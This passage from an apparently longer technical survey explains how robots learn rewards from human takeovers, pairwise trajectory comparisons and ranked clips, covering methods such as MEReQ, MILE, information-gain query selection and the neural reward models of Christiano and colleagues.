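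Suppose the owner of the delivery robot takes over at the fork and steers it into the dry lane. HG-DAgger adds that turn to the training examples for the robot to copy. A learner that infers a reward can instead raise its estimate of how bad mud is, and so avoid mud on streets where the owner has never intervened. But it needs a model of why people take over, which copying does not require.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) observed that people tend to take over when a robot arm has trouble entering a bottleneck in the task, and return control once the arm is through. Their method still copied actions, but used the takeovers as an implicit reward that determined how much each example counted.

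RLIF, a 2023 method by Luo and colleagues, bases its reward on takeovers, giving a negative reward where the human steps in and zero everywhere else. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık objects that a uniform penalty loses information about how the human corrected the robot and what they were trying to achieve. The penalty is the same whether the human keeps the robot out of a puddle or out of the path of a lorry, so it also doesn't reflect how much danger the robot was in.

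Two recent systems for robot arms use more of this information. Mo and colleagues treat a takeover as a preference for the human's action over the one the robot had proposed, and reduce that preference's influence once the robot's action seems at least as good. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) predicts how a human would correct each proposed action and how consistent the correction would be in each dimension of movement. The robot has to stay close to the human's action in dimensions where corrections are consistent, and has more freedom where they vary. Both systems also receive a separate reward for the task, so they don't have to infer the goal from the takeovers.

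### When nobody steps in

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning from Interventions* that a supervisor's inaction, like an intervention, provides information about the quality of the current state, the action, or both. Their learning method expresses this information as constraints on the learner's value function.

At the fork, for example, we could call an action acceptable if its Q-value is above some threshold. When the owner lets the robot drive on, the learner infers that the robot's action was above the threshold. When the owner takes over, the learner infers that the robot's behaviour had fallen below the threshold and that the owner's action was better. The first inference is weak, since an acceptable action may be far from the best one, but it applies to every moment without a takeover, and there are usually many.

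With a human expert, the method learned collision avoidance from scratch in a driving task after about one minute (a few hundred samples) of expert control, not counting the time the expert spent watching. A journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning*, followed in 2021. According to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), the method updates the policy in the whole region around each intervention, which suits people who assume that a robot won't make the same mistake twice.

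### Learning only what the existing policy lacks

A robot that needs only occasional takeovers already does most of the task well. If the learner infers a complete reward from the takeovers, it has to rediscover all the preferences that the robot already satisfies. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEReQ*, infer only the difference, which they call the residual reward:

human's reward = existing policy's reward + w_R·Φ_R

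Φ_R lists the features on which the two rewards differ, and w_R gives their weights. The learner does not need to know the existing policy's reward, because it assumes that this policy is Boltzmann-rational. It can therefore infer the differences between the actions' Q-values from the log-probabilities that the policy assigns to those actions.

Suppose the delivery robot's existing policy penalises steps but not mud. At the first fork, the muddy lane is worth −4 and the dry lane −7, so with β = 1 the robot takes the muddy lane 95 per cent of the time. If the learner infers a residual reward of −3 per muddy square, it multiplies the muddy lane's probability by e⁻⁶, leaves the dry lane's unchanged, and rescales. The robot now takes the dry lane 95 per cent of the time. The full reward would give exactly the same probability, but the learner computed it without being given the cost of a step.

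MEReQ works as follows:

1. The learner sets the residual weights to zero and starts with the existing policy.
2. The robot runs its current policy while the human watches and takes over whenever they want.
3. If the human was in control for less than a chosen share of the time, such as 5 per cent, training ends.
4. Otherwise, the learner runs the current policy in a simulator. It moves the residual weights towards the features of the human's segments and away from those the policy produces over the same length of time.
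5. It updates the policy for the new residual reward, as in the example, and repeats step 4 until the weights settle. It then returns to step 2.

The update in step 4 has the same form as the update from a single push, but it compares the human's driving with the policy's average behaviour instead of with one planned path.

Chen and colleagues tested the method with a human expert on two tasks. In a highway simulator, the existing policy changed lanes freely, but the human wanted the car to stay on the right. On a real robot arm, the existing policy pushed a wine bottle at any height, but the human wanted it to push near the base. The table gives the number of time steps the human had to control before the takeover rate fell to 5 per cent.

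| Method | Highway | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| MEReQ | 654 | 423 |
| Full reward, starting from the existing policy | 1,270 | 564 |
| Full reward, starting from a random policy | 2,482 | 879 |

MEReQ needed 49 per cent less human control than the better alternative in the highway task and 25 per cent less in the bottle task. Each method had only three trials, and the confidence intervals for the top two rows nearly touch in the highway task and overlap slightly in the bottle task.

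The human trials did not include a method that copies actions, but a simulated version of the bottle task did. A program played the expert and earned an average return of −116. MEReQ reached −141, HG-DAgger, which copies the expert's actions, reached −158, and the full-reward method that started from the existing policy reached −214. MEReQ's advantage therefore came from keeping what the existing policy had already learned, since inferring a full reward did worse than copying.

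MEReQ also uses the periods without takeovers. It discards the last part of each stretch of robot control, when something was presumably going wrong, and treats the rest as if the human had done it. In simulation, the expert control needed to reach the 5 per cent threshold fell from 3,338 steps to 2,342 in the bottle task but rose from 1,990 to 2,252 on the highway, and both differences are within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues found that the extra data made training more stable once takeovers were rare. They describe treating the robot's behaviour as the human's own as a heuristic. It doesn't account for the possibility that the human merely tolerated the behaviour.

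### Modelling the decision to take over

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace this heuristic with a model of the human's decision. A supervisor has to step in before seeing the robot's next action, so they compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do. If a is the action they would take in state s, the probability of a takeover is

P(takeover | s, a) = F(Q(s, a) − [average of Q(s, b) over the actions b they expect] − c)

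F is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The constant c is the effort of taking over. The learner averages this probability over the actions that a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 might prefer.

Suppose the owner expects the robot to go through the mud at the first fork, and c is 2. If each muddy square is as bad for them as three steps, the dry lane is better by 3, and the probability of a takeover is 0.80. If they don't mind mud, it is 0.02. Now suppose they do nothing, and the robot drives through the mud. The probability of this is 0.20 if they dislike mud and 0.98 if they don't mind it, so their inaction favours the second possibility by about five to one. If the owner is upstairs and c is 5, the probabilities of inaction are 0.98 and almost 1, so the learner can infer almost nothing from it.

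The inference also depends on what the owner expected. If they thought the robot would take the dry lane, the probabilities are reversed. An owner who dislikes mud would do nothing with probability 0.98, and one who wanted the shorter route would do nothing with probability 0.20. A learner that wrongly assumes the owner expected the robot to go through the mud would draw the opposite of the correct conclusion.

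MILE therefore trains two neural networks, one for the human's policy and one for how the human expects the robot to act. It fits both to the record of when the human took over, and also fits the policy network to the actions the human then took. Like MEReQ, it replaces Q-values with log-probabilities, so the whole model can be written in terms of policies. It produces a new policy for the robot, but no separate reward that could be used to plan in a different environment.

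In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat the alternatives, including HG-DAgger and RLIF. However, the simulated human used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in, so the learner started with the right model of that human. The tests with people are more informative. A person with a game controller supervised a real robot arm as it tried to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. With MILE, the arm reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the methods that copy actions barely improved. The starting policy came from 120 human demonstrations, so the 12 supervised attempts were a small part of the total human effort.

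Ten other people then supervised the same task, with takeover rates of about 30 to 40 per cent. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained only to classify them, and better than always predicting no takeover. This supports the model, although Korkmaz and Bıyık had to set c and the noise separately for each task. They also note that the model considers only the current state, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot recovers, and that it assumes people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

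### What makes people step in

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how people decide when to correct a robot. Sixty participants each supervised an arm through 64 attempts to place coloured shapes in matching holes. Without help, the robot's plans would have succeeded 75 per cent of the time for half of the participants and 25 per cent for the other half. The researchers also varied whether the arm's motion was direct, exaggerated to make the target obvious early ("legible"), or misleading at first. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it was following fixed plans.

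People corrected the competent robot sooner than the incompetent one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and correct it later. With legible motion, they stepped in on the competent robot after an average of 13.6 seconds, when 16 per cent of the path remained, compared with 14.8 seconds and 4 per cent for the incompetent robot. The result for direct motion was similar.

| Average per participant | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
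|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Planned successes that people corrected | 9.8% | 2.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Making the robot's motion legible did not significantly improve people's judgement of whether a correction was needed.

This result is hard to explain with MILE's formula, in which someone who expects the robot to act well has less reason to take over. The same reasoning led the researchers to the wrong prediction. The model could fit the result if c were lower for a robot with a good record, but c is constant within each task. A robot that learns from takeovers also becomes more competent, so the standard people apply to it may change during training.

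A learner should also be much more cautious about treating inaction as approval when the robot is incompetent. The incompetent robot planned 48 failures and 16 successes. At the average rates in the table, people let about 5.4 of the failures and 15.7 of the successes pass, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with about 1 per cent for the competent robot.

Wang and colleagues give the opposite advice. They report that failures made up 7.1 per cent of uncorrected attempts for the competent robot and 4.1 per cent for the incompetent one. The second figure does not fit their other results, because 5.4 failures are more than 8 per cent even of all 64 attempts, including the corrected ones.

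### Learning from the moments before and after

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned corrections from this experimental setting into pairwise comparisons. They used 876 corrections and report 120 participants, although the 2025 paper they cite for the data reports 60.

A correction divides the robot's planned path in two: the part it completed before the human stepped in and the part it never carried out. Wang and Fitzgerald tried two ways of making pairs from each side. After the takeover, they compared the human's path with the abandoned part of the plan, either as wholes or at 30 matched points. Before it, they assumed either that the robot's behaviour got worse at every step, or that it improved up to some unobserved peak and then got worse. A neural network learned a value V that satisfied as many of these comparisons as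 possible, with

P(x preferred to y) = F((V(x) − V(y))/σ)

where σ is the assumed noise and F is the same function as in MILE. The inputs described the motion relative to a possible goal, such as its distance from the goal and how directly the arm was heading there.

Nobody can observe people's true values, so Wang and Fitzgerald used two indirect tests. In the first, the learner assigned probabilities to where the human wanted the object to go, using a grid of positions one centimetre apart. KL divergence measured how far these probabilities were from a narrow distribution around the true goal, with 0 for a perfect match. In the second, another network used the recent history of V to predict how soon the human would step in.

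| Pairs | Goal inference (KL divergence) | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole paths | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| After: matched points | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Before: worse at every step | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before: peak, then decline | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

Pairs from after the takeover gave the best goal inference, and pairs from before it gave the best forecasts. But how the researchers built the pairs mattered just as much, since comparing whole paths after the takeover gave the worst goal inference of all. A whole-path comparison averages over the path and can hide where the human disagreed with the robot. For behaviour before the takeover, comparing neighbouring moments worked better than comparing moments far apart. Goal inference was much worse when values were a weighted sum of the inputs than when they came from the neural network. The weighted sum had a KL divergence of at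 least 1.5 for every kind of pair.

Combining the matched-point values with the "worse at every step" values worked well on both tests, though not significantly better than the stronger set alone on either. The combination did about as well on people whose corrections it had not seen in training. Shuffling the order of its values made its forecasts worse, so they depended on how the values changed over time, not just on how high or low they were. The combination also beat a version of MILE on both tests, but Wang and Fitzgerald had adapted MILE to learn values instead of policies, so this was not a test of the original method.

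The main limitation is that the learned values were never used to control a robot, so the results cannot show whether a robot that optimised them would behave better or need fewer corrections. Training also used the true goal, which in ordinary use may be what the robot has to find out. Because the network adjusted V to make the comparisons point to that goal, the goal-inference scores measure how well this supervised training carried over to new corrections.

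The network only had to predict when the human would step in, not whether they would, because every path in the dataset contained a correction. The researchers also excluded corrections in the last tenth of the planned path. People often corrected the incompetent robot that late, so the dataset probably contains few of the cases where they were most tolerant. The assumption that behaviour gets worse at every step may fit those cases less well.

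### The cost of watching

These methods reduce the time people spend in control, but someone still has to watch. Chen and colleagues count only the steps the human controls. When the human controls only 5 per cent of the steps, they watch 19 for every one they control, so each correction requires more attention as the robot improves. With action queries, the human can do something else until a query arrives.

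Some tasks still need frequent takeovers. In three real tasks, the takeover rates for Zhao and colleagues' method were 12, 17 and 65 per cent, compared with 23, 62 and 85 per cent for an earlier method. In the last task, aligning a piece of cloth with a frame, a supervisor would have had to take over often with either method.

Learning from interventions is most worthwhile when a person must supervise the robot for safety anyway, because the takeovers then require almost no extra effort. If the person is watching only to teach the robot, a method that lets it ask for help when it is unsure may take less of their time, provided that the robot can recognise when it is about to fail.

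Inattention also makes the data worse, because a supervisor who looks at their phone produces the same record as one who approves of everything the robot does. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people who expected to be paid for the robot's successes still missed about one in nine of the incompetent robot's failures. The researchers consider missed corrections more harmful than unnecessary ones, because an unnecessary correction still shows the robot a valid way to do the task, while a missed one can teach it that a failure was correct. They nevertheless suggest that designers consider having competent robots make occasional harmless mistakes to reduce unnecessary interventions. If this also made supervisors more tolerant, it could replace unnecessary corrections with missed ones.

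## Choosing two trajectories for a human to compare

The learner shows a person two short clips of trajectories, and the person picks the better one without having to control or supervise the robot. This suits tasks that people can judge but find hard to demonstrate, such as moving a seven-jointed arm. It also helps when people would not want a robot to copy them. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Basu and colleagues which suggests that people prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Each choice between two clips gives the learner very little information, so a great deal depends on which two it shows.

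### A plane through the space of weights

The usual model of the answer is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule with two options:

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂ | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·Ψ)), where Ψ = Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂)

The weights for which w·Ψ = 0 form a plane through the origin, and someone whose weights lie on it is equally likely to pick either trajectory. Each answer makes the weights on one side of the plane more probable and those on the other side less probable. The direction of Ψ determines where the plane lies, and the length of Ψ determines how sharply the probability of picking a given trajectory changes from one side to the other.

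At the first fork, the dry lane minus the muddy lane gives Ψ = (3, −2), and w·Ψ is 1 under reward A and −1 under reward B, so the two rewards lie on opposite sides of the plane. At the longer fork, Ψ is (9, −6), which is three times as long but has the same direction, so the plane is the same. w·Ψ is 3 under A and −3 under B. With β = 1, the human picks the lane that is better for them 95 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent at the first fork.

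An answer with two possible values gives at most 1 bit of information. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely rewards therefore takes at least ten answers, even if the human never makes a mistake and every question splits the remaining candidates in half. Pairs chosen at random often give much less information per answer, because one trajectory may be better under nearly every remaining reward.

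### Volume removal and its blind spot

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) proposed choosing the pair for which the human's answer should remove the most volume from the space of possible rewards. Their learner creates new trajectories that obey the system's dynamics. They proved a bound on the number of iterations it needs to converge. In a driving simulator, it learned faster than methods that did not choose their queries actively or did not create new ones.

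To calculate the volume, the learner multiplies the probability of each candidate reward by the likelihood of the answer, but does not rescale the results to add up to 1. Whatever is missing from the total is the volume removed. If the learner expects the human to pick ξ₁ with probability p, that answer removes 1 − p and the other removes p. The expected volume removed is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

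This score is highest when p is 0.5, so the rule favours questions whose answers the learner cannot predict. But Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that an answer can be unpredictable because the question is pointless. If the robot shows the same lane twice, the human can only pick at random, and the pair gets the highest possible score. Either answer halves every candidate's probability, and rescaling restores the posterior the learner had before the question.

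They also explain why volume removal worked in practice. The search for the best pair usually ends at a local optimum, which can be more informative than the global one, so a more thorough search could make the questions worse.

### Questions that people can answer

Expected information gain does not have this flaw, because it subtracts the randomness in the human's own choice:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

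The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the human's, which is high when they find the two trajectories about equally good. The table applies both rules to four pairs, with A and B equally likely and β = 1. All columns except the second are in bits.

| Pair | Volume removal | Learner's uncertainty | Human's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same lane twice | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
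| The lanes at the first fork | 0.50 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| The lanes at the longer fork | 0.50 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Two dry routes of four and seven steps | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

Volume removal rejects the last pair, whose answer is predictable, but cannot distinguish between the other three. Information gain favours the longer fork, where the learner cannot predict the answer but the human can give it reliably. It needs no separate term for how easy the question is to answer, and it takes about as much computation as volume removal.

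Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the user's ideal. Volume removal may lead it to ask the user to compare 4.9 and 5.1, which splits the range in half but is nearly impossible to answer. Speeds of 2 and 8 split the range at the same point if people prefer the speed closer to their ideal. For someone whose ideal is 4, the first two speeds are off by 0.9 and 1.1, and the second two are off by 2 and 4.

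They compared the rules in four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, with 100 random rewards for each. Information gain learned faster in all four. The simulated users made fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, especially on the early questions, but only slightly fewer than with random pairs. Much of the difference in mistakes between information gain and volume removal therefore came from volume removal choosing pairs that were hard to decide between.

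In the user studies, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot arm. For each task, each participant received 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them.

- People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005).
- They reported fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, significantly so in driving and tossing.
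- In those two tasks, they preferred the final trajectory from the reward learned by information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers did not make this comparison for the real arm.

Participants had ranked the features beforehand to encourage consistent answers, which may have made all the questions easier than in ordinary use. The 2020 paper mentions later work by Habibian and colleagues, who found that easy questions may lead people to think the robot doesn't understand what it has in fact learned.

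Both rules choose one question at a time. The 2019 paper claimed that choosing questions this way by information gain comes close to the best possible series of questions, but Bıyık and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it has no such guarantee. The guarantee would require that earlier answers never make a later question more informative on average, and sometimes they do. Volume removal has a guarantee, but only for the volume before rescaling. Showing the same lane twice removes plenty of that volume, so the guarantee is a poor guide to how fast the learner learns.

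### When to stop asking

If each question has a cost c, measured in the same units as information, the learner can look for the pair with the highest value of

information gain − c

and stop when even the best pair scores below zero. Suppose a question costs 0.2 bits and the robot can ask about either fork. It asks about the longer fork once, because 0.72 is more than 0.2. Either answer leaves a posterior of about 0.95 to 0.05, so asking again would gain only 0.16 bits, and the robot stops.

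The cost can vary between questions, and Bıyık and colleagues tested a cost that is lower when the two trajectories differ mainly in one feature, since people may find such pairs easier to interpret. In simulation, the rule ended the questioning near the point where total information gained minus total cost was highest. However, the researchers had first tuned the cost on 100 simulated users whose true rewards they knew. A designer would instead have to decide how many bits of information a minute of someone's time is worth.

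They present a proof that stopping is optimal exactly when the best score is negative. But the proof assumes that any further questions are fixed in advance, whereas a learner can choose its second question after hearing the first answer. Suppose a person cares only about a robot arm's speed or only about its height, and the learner doesn't know which, or whether the person wants more or less of it. The person answers at random if asked about the one they don't care about, so a question about either gains 0.5 bits. Another question, which reveals which one they care about with 80 per cent reliability, gains only 0.28 bits, but the best follow-up then gains 0.8. If these are the only questions available and the rule subtracts 0.52 bits for each one, it stops at once, although asking two would gain 1.08 bits and subtract only 1.04. The rule is still a reasonable guide, but it can stop too early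 and, unlike the expected-gain rule of Cohn and colleagues, it can also ask a question whose answer would not change what the robot does.

### Asking several questions at once

Finding a good pair of trajectories can take longer than comparing them. In one user study by Bıyık and colleagues, a robot using volume removal needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait. To reduce this time, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) has the learner choose a batch of questions together and update its posterior only after the human has answered them all.

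When questions are asked in a batch, the learner cannot use one answer to choose the next question. With error-free answers, three questions about speed asked one after another can narrow a range of 10 metres per second to 1.25, but three asked in a batch can only divide it into four parts of 2.5. The loss is smaller when there are several weights to learn, because each question can be about a different weight. Three planes in different directions can divide a three-dimensional space of weights into eight regions, as many as three questions asked in sequence could distinguish.

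A batch therefore needs variety, but the highest-scoring pairs tend to be near-copies of each other. Two questions about the longer fork gain 0.72 bits each when considered alone, but only 0.89 together. Bıyık and Sadigh describe four ways to fill a batch:

- Greedy selection takes the pairs with the highest individual scores.
- Medoid selection sorts the best pairs into clusters with similar feature differences and takes the most central pair from each.
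- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but only with pairs on the outer boundary of the set, where the feature differences are most extreme.
- Successive elimination repeatedly compares two similar pairs and discards the less informative one, until only enough for the batch remain.

A later paper, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), applies medoid selection to pairs with high information gain. It uses medoids because a medoid is one of the available pairs, while the average of a cluster might not match any pair that the robot can show.

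Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), examines these methods and other ways to ask for comparisons. It reports that, in tests with 100 simulated rewards per environment, successive elimination was significantly better than the other three rules in every environment except an arm-reaching task, where boundary medoids did about as well. Clustering alone was less useful, and ordinary medoid selection significantly beat greedy selection only in the tossing task.

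### More than two possible answers

People sometimes see no real difference between two trajectories. If the learner makes them choose anyway, it treats a coin flip as evidence. Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" option and a threshold δ for the smallest difference that people notice. If D is the return of ξ₁ minus that of ξ₂, and β = 1, the probabilities are

P(ξ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − D))

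P(ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + D))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(ξ₁) × P(ξ₂)

With δ = 1, someone who values both trajectories equally answers "about equal" 46 per cent of the time, and someone who values them 3 apart gives that answer 10 per cent of the time. The answer is therefore evidence for weights close to the plane. In simulation, offering this option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. Identical trajectories also no longer had the highest volume-removal score, although learning was still faster with information gain.

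Showing more trajectories also raises the maximum amount of information an answer can give. Picking the best of four gives at most 2 bits. A full ranking of four has 24 possible results and gives at most 4.6 bits, but the human has to watch four clips and remember them all.

With a scaled answer, the human uses a slider to show how strongly they prefer one trajectory to the other. According to Bıyık, if the user makes no errors, moving the slider all the way to one end lets the learner rule out more than half of the weight space, because the preference must be strong as well as in the right direction. Any position in between gives an equation instead of an inequality, which confines the weights to a plane. It would take many pairwise answers to do that. But two people with the same preferences may use a slider differently, so the learner also has to model what each position means.

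### Rewards that are not weighted sums

No weight on speed can express a preference for a moderate pace, because a weighted sum always favours either going faster or going slower. A designer could add the distance from an ideal speed as another feature, but would have to know the ideal in advance. In one of Bıyık's examples, a robot plays a variant of mini-golf with eight targets of different value. A weighted sum of the shot's angle and speed also could not represent a reward with eight separate peaks.

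Biyik, Huynh and colleagues, in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replace the weights with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. It assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. A common measure of similarity is

k(ξ, ξ′) = exp(−‖Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)‖² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how far apart two trajectories can be and still have closely related rewards. If the human prefers a shot at one target, the learner raises its estimate for similar shots and hardly changes its estimate for shots at the other side of the course. The Bradley-Terry model and the formula for information gain still apply, with the posterior now covering reward functions instead of weights.

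Since an answer no longer affects all trajectories at once, the learner may need more answers. Biyik and colleagues describe the same trade-off in learning from demonstrations, where some methods need a highly structured reward and less structured methods need far more data. Neural reward models are even more flexible and usually need more comparisons.

### Telling the robot what to change

A comparison shows which trajectory is better but not why. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the human watches one trajectory and makes a remark such as "move farther from the stove". The remark implies a comparison between that trajectory and an improved one that nobody has seen.

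To work out what the improved one would be like, the learner first trains on pairs of trajectories with remarks that describe how they differ. One neural network turns each trajectory into a vector z, and a language model turns each remark into a vector l. Training adjusts both so that the probability that a remark describes the change from trajectory A to trajectory B is

1 / (1 + exp(−l·(z_B − z_A)))

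Adding l to z then gives the position of an imaginary trajectory with the requested change. The learner treats the human as preferring this trajectory to the original, using the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that the requested change is better than others the human could have requested, so one remark gives several comparisons. For example, someone who mentions the stove probably cares more about it than about the speed.

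The learner can use information gain to choose which trajectory to show. It models the human as asking for changes that would bring the trajectory closer to their ideal, and selects a trajectory for which the request is hard to predict but the human would be sure what to ask for.

In two simulated tasks with robot arms, rewards learned from language improved faster than those learned from pairwise comparisons, and faster still when the trajectories were actively chosen. The comparison method used random pairs, so these tests do not show whether language would beat well-chosen pairs.

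Hirota and colleagues then ran three studies, each with ten people, in which a real robot arm had to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Language feedback received subjective scores that were 23.9 per cent higher on average than those for pairwise comparisons, and it was 11.3 per cent more time-efficient. Active selection raised the subjective scores by a further 8.31 per cent over random selection.

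This does not include the preparation work. For the spoon task, the researchers collected 321 trajectories and 496 sentences, based on the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. They used a language model to produce variations of the sentences. A remark about another feature, such as motor noise, might not correspond to any direction the learner has learned.

### Learning what a setting does to the person

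All these methods assume that the learner has access to the features of the trajectories it shows. For a wearable robot, such as an exoskeleton that helps someone walk, the relevant features include effects on the wearer, like how much energy walking takes. The same settings affect people differently, so the wearer has to try them before the learner can measure the result.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) has the learner build two models at once. A forward model predicts the outcomes of each setting for a person, and a Gaussian process estimates how much the person values those outcomes. In each trial, the person tries a new setting and says whether it is better or worse than the previous one. After the last trial, the learner uses both models to select the setting with the highest expected reward.

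Ordinary information gain would choose the setting whose predicted outcomes make the most informative comparison with the last trial. If the forward model is wrong, though, the setting may have quite different outcomes, and the person never makes the comparison that the learner had planned. Park and Collins's rule, Boundary Lookahead, considers a set of settings where the person's preference is unclear and trials could improve the predictions. It scores a new setting τ by how much trying it should reduce the average uncertainty U over that set:

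score(τ) = U(now) − average of U(after trying τ)

A trial can therefore score well because it reveals a preference or because it helps the learner predict the outcomes of later trials.

They tested the rule on 30 simulated users with eight outcomes each. The table shows how many trials the learner needed to predict preferences with 10 per cent error, and how long those trials would take at two minutes each.

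| How the learner chose settings | Trials | Time |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| By information gain | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| By Boundary Lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Nearly 14 hours is still a lot to ask of a real user, but in many of the test pairs the two trajectories were almost equally good. When Park and Collins left out the closest pairs, about 50 trials, or an hour and 40 minutes, were enough.

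Choosing by information gain lost its advantage as the number of outcomes grew, and with the most outcomes tested it needed more trials than choosing at random. Park and Collins suggest that it favours regions where the candidate rewards disagree only because the learner has little data there. This finding limits how far the results of Bıyık and colleagues apply, since their tasks had six features or fewer.

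The learned reward was most useful when the available settings changed. With the full range available, Boundary Lookahead and information gain led to about equally good final settings. The researchers also restricted four of the eight controls, as a different device or a safety rule might. Across 210 sets of restrictions, Boundary Lookahead came closest on average to the best available setting. A method that only searched for the best setting would need new trials for each set of restrictions.

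The method has not yet been tested with people, so it is unknown whether real preferences are smooth and stable enough for it to work as well as it did in simulation. Designers of a trial with people would also have to decide which outcomes to measure. In the simulations, leaving out an outcome the wearer cared about increased the error sharply, while including irrelevant ones increased it only modestly. Park and Collins therefore recommend keeping any outcome that plausibly matters to the wearer, but not adding measurements without a good reason.

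## Training neural reward models on ranked demonstrations and trajectory segments

Most of the learners described so far use a short list of features that a designer chose. This works for muddy squares and tilted mugs, but such a list is hard to write for the pixels of a video game or the joint movements of a backflip. A neural network can compute the reward directly from the observation, such as a few consecutive video frames. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that people could train such a network by comparing short clips, and that a deep reinforcement learning agent could then learn from its rewards. Because the network has thousands of parameters instead of a handful of weights, the learner usually keeps a single best fit rather than a full posterior.

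### The loss on one pair of clips

The network scores every observation in a segment, and the learner adds up the scores. For two segments, the totals R₁ and R₂ replace w·Φ in the Bradley-Terry model, so with β = 1 the predicted probability that the human prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)). The cross-entropy loss for the pair is −ln of the predicted probability of the human's actual answer. Training adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the sum of these losses, which is equivalent to finding the reward that makes the human's answers most probable.

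Suppose the delivery robot's network scores three steps on a dry road as −1, −1 and −1, and three steps with a puddle in the middle as −1, −2 and −1. The totals are −3 and −4, so it predicts that the owner will prefer the dry clip with probability 0.73. If the owner does, the loss is 0.31. If the owner prefers the puddle, the loss is 1.31. Training then widens or narrows the gap between the totals in proportion to the probability the network gave to the answer the owner didn't choose, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so surprising answers change the network more. The network can't learn from one answer which of the three steps mattered, so it has to learn that from other pairs.

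If the owner calls the clips equally good, the learner averages the two losses, which gives 0.81. The lowest possible loss for that answer is 0.69, when the clips' totals are equal.

One mistaken answer can distort the fit. If the predicted total rewards of two segments differ by 10 and the human presses the wrong key, the loss is about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so no answer can have a loss above 3.

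Only the difference between the clips' total scores matters, so adding 5 to the score of every observation has no effect when the clips are equally long. Comparisons of equal-length clips therefore cannot show whether an extra second of activity is worth having, which helps to explain some of the failures below.

### Acting, asking and refitting

Three processes run at the same time in the method of Christiano and colleagues:

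1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes it to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. The learner picks pairs of clips from this behaviour and shows them to a human.
3. The reward network refits itself to the answers.

As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no earlier clip showed, and the next questions cover those situations. The learner chose pairs of clips on which three separately trained networks disagreed. This rule is cruder than information gain, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

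Contractors compared 700 pairs of trajectory segments per task for most of the eight simulated robotics tasks, and 5,500 pairs per game for seven Atari games. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The agent never received the true reward, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

In the robotics tasks, training on 700 answers from a program that knew the true reward worked nearly as well as training on that reward directly, and 1,400 answers worked slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes the task easier to learn. Answers from people ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except in one task where they were better. The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 answers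 from the program, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Beam Rider and Pong, but remained behind in Breakout and Space Invaders. Each task had only one run with human answers, so small differences between people and the program are weak evidence that one was better.

The method is most useful where no reward function exists. The researchers used 900 comparisons, which they made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips.

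### Why the clips are short, and what they leave out

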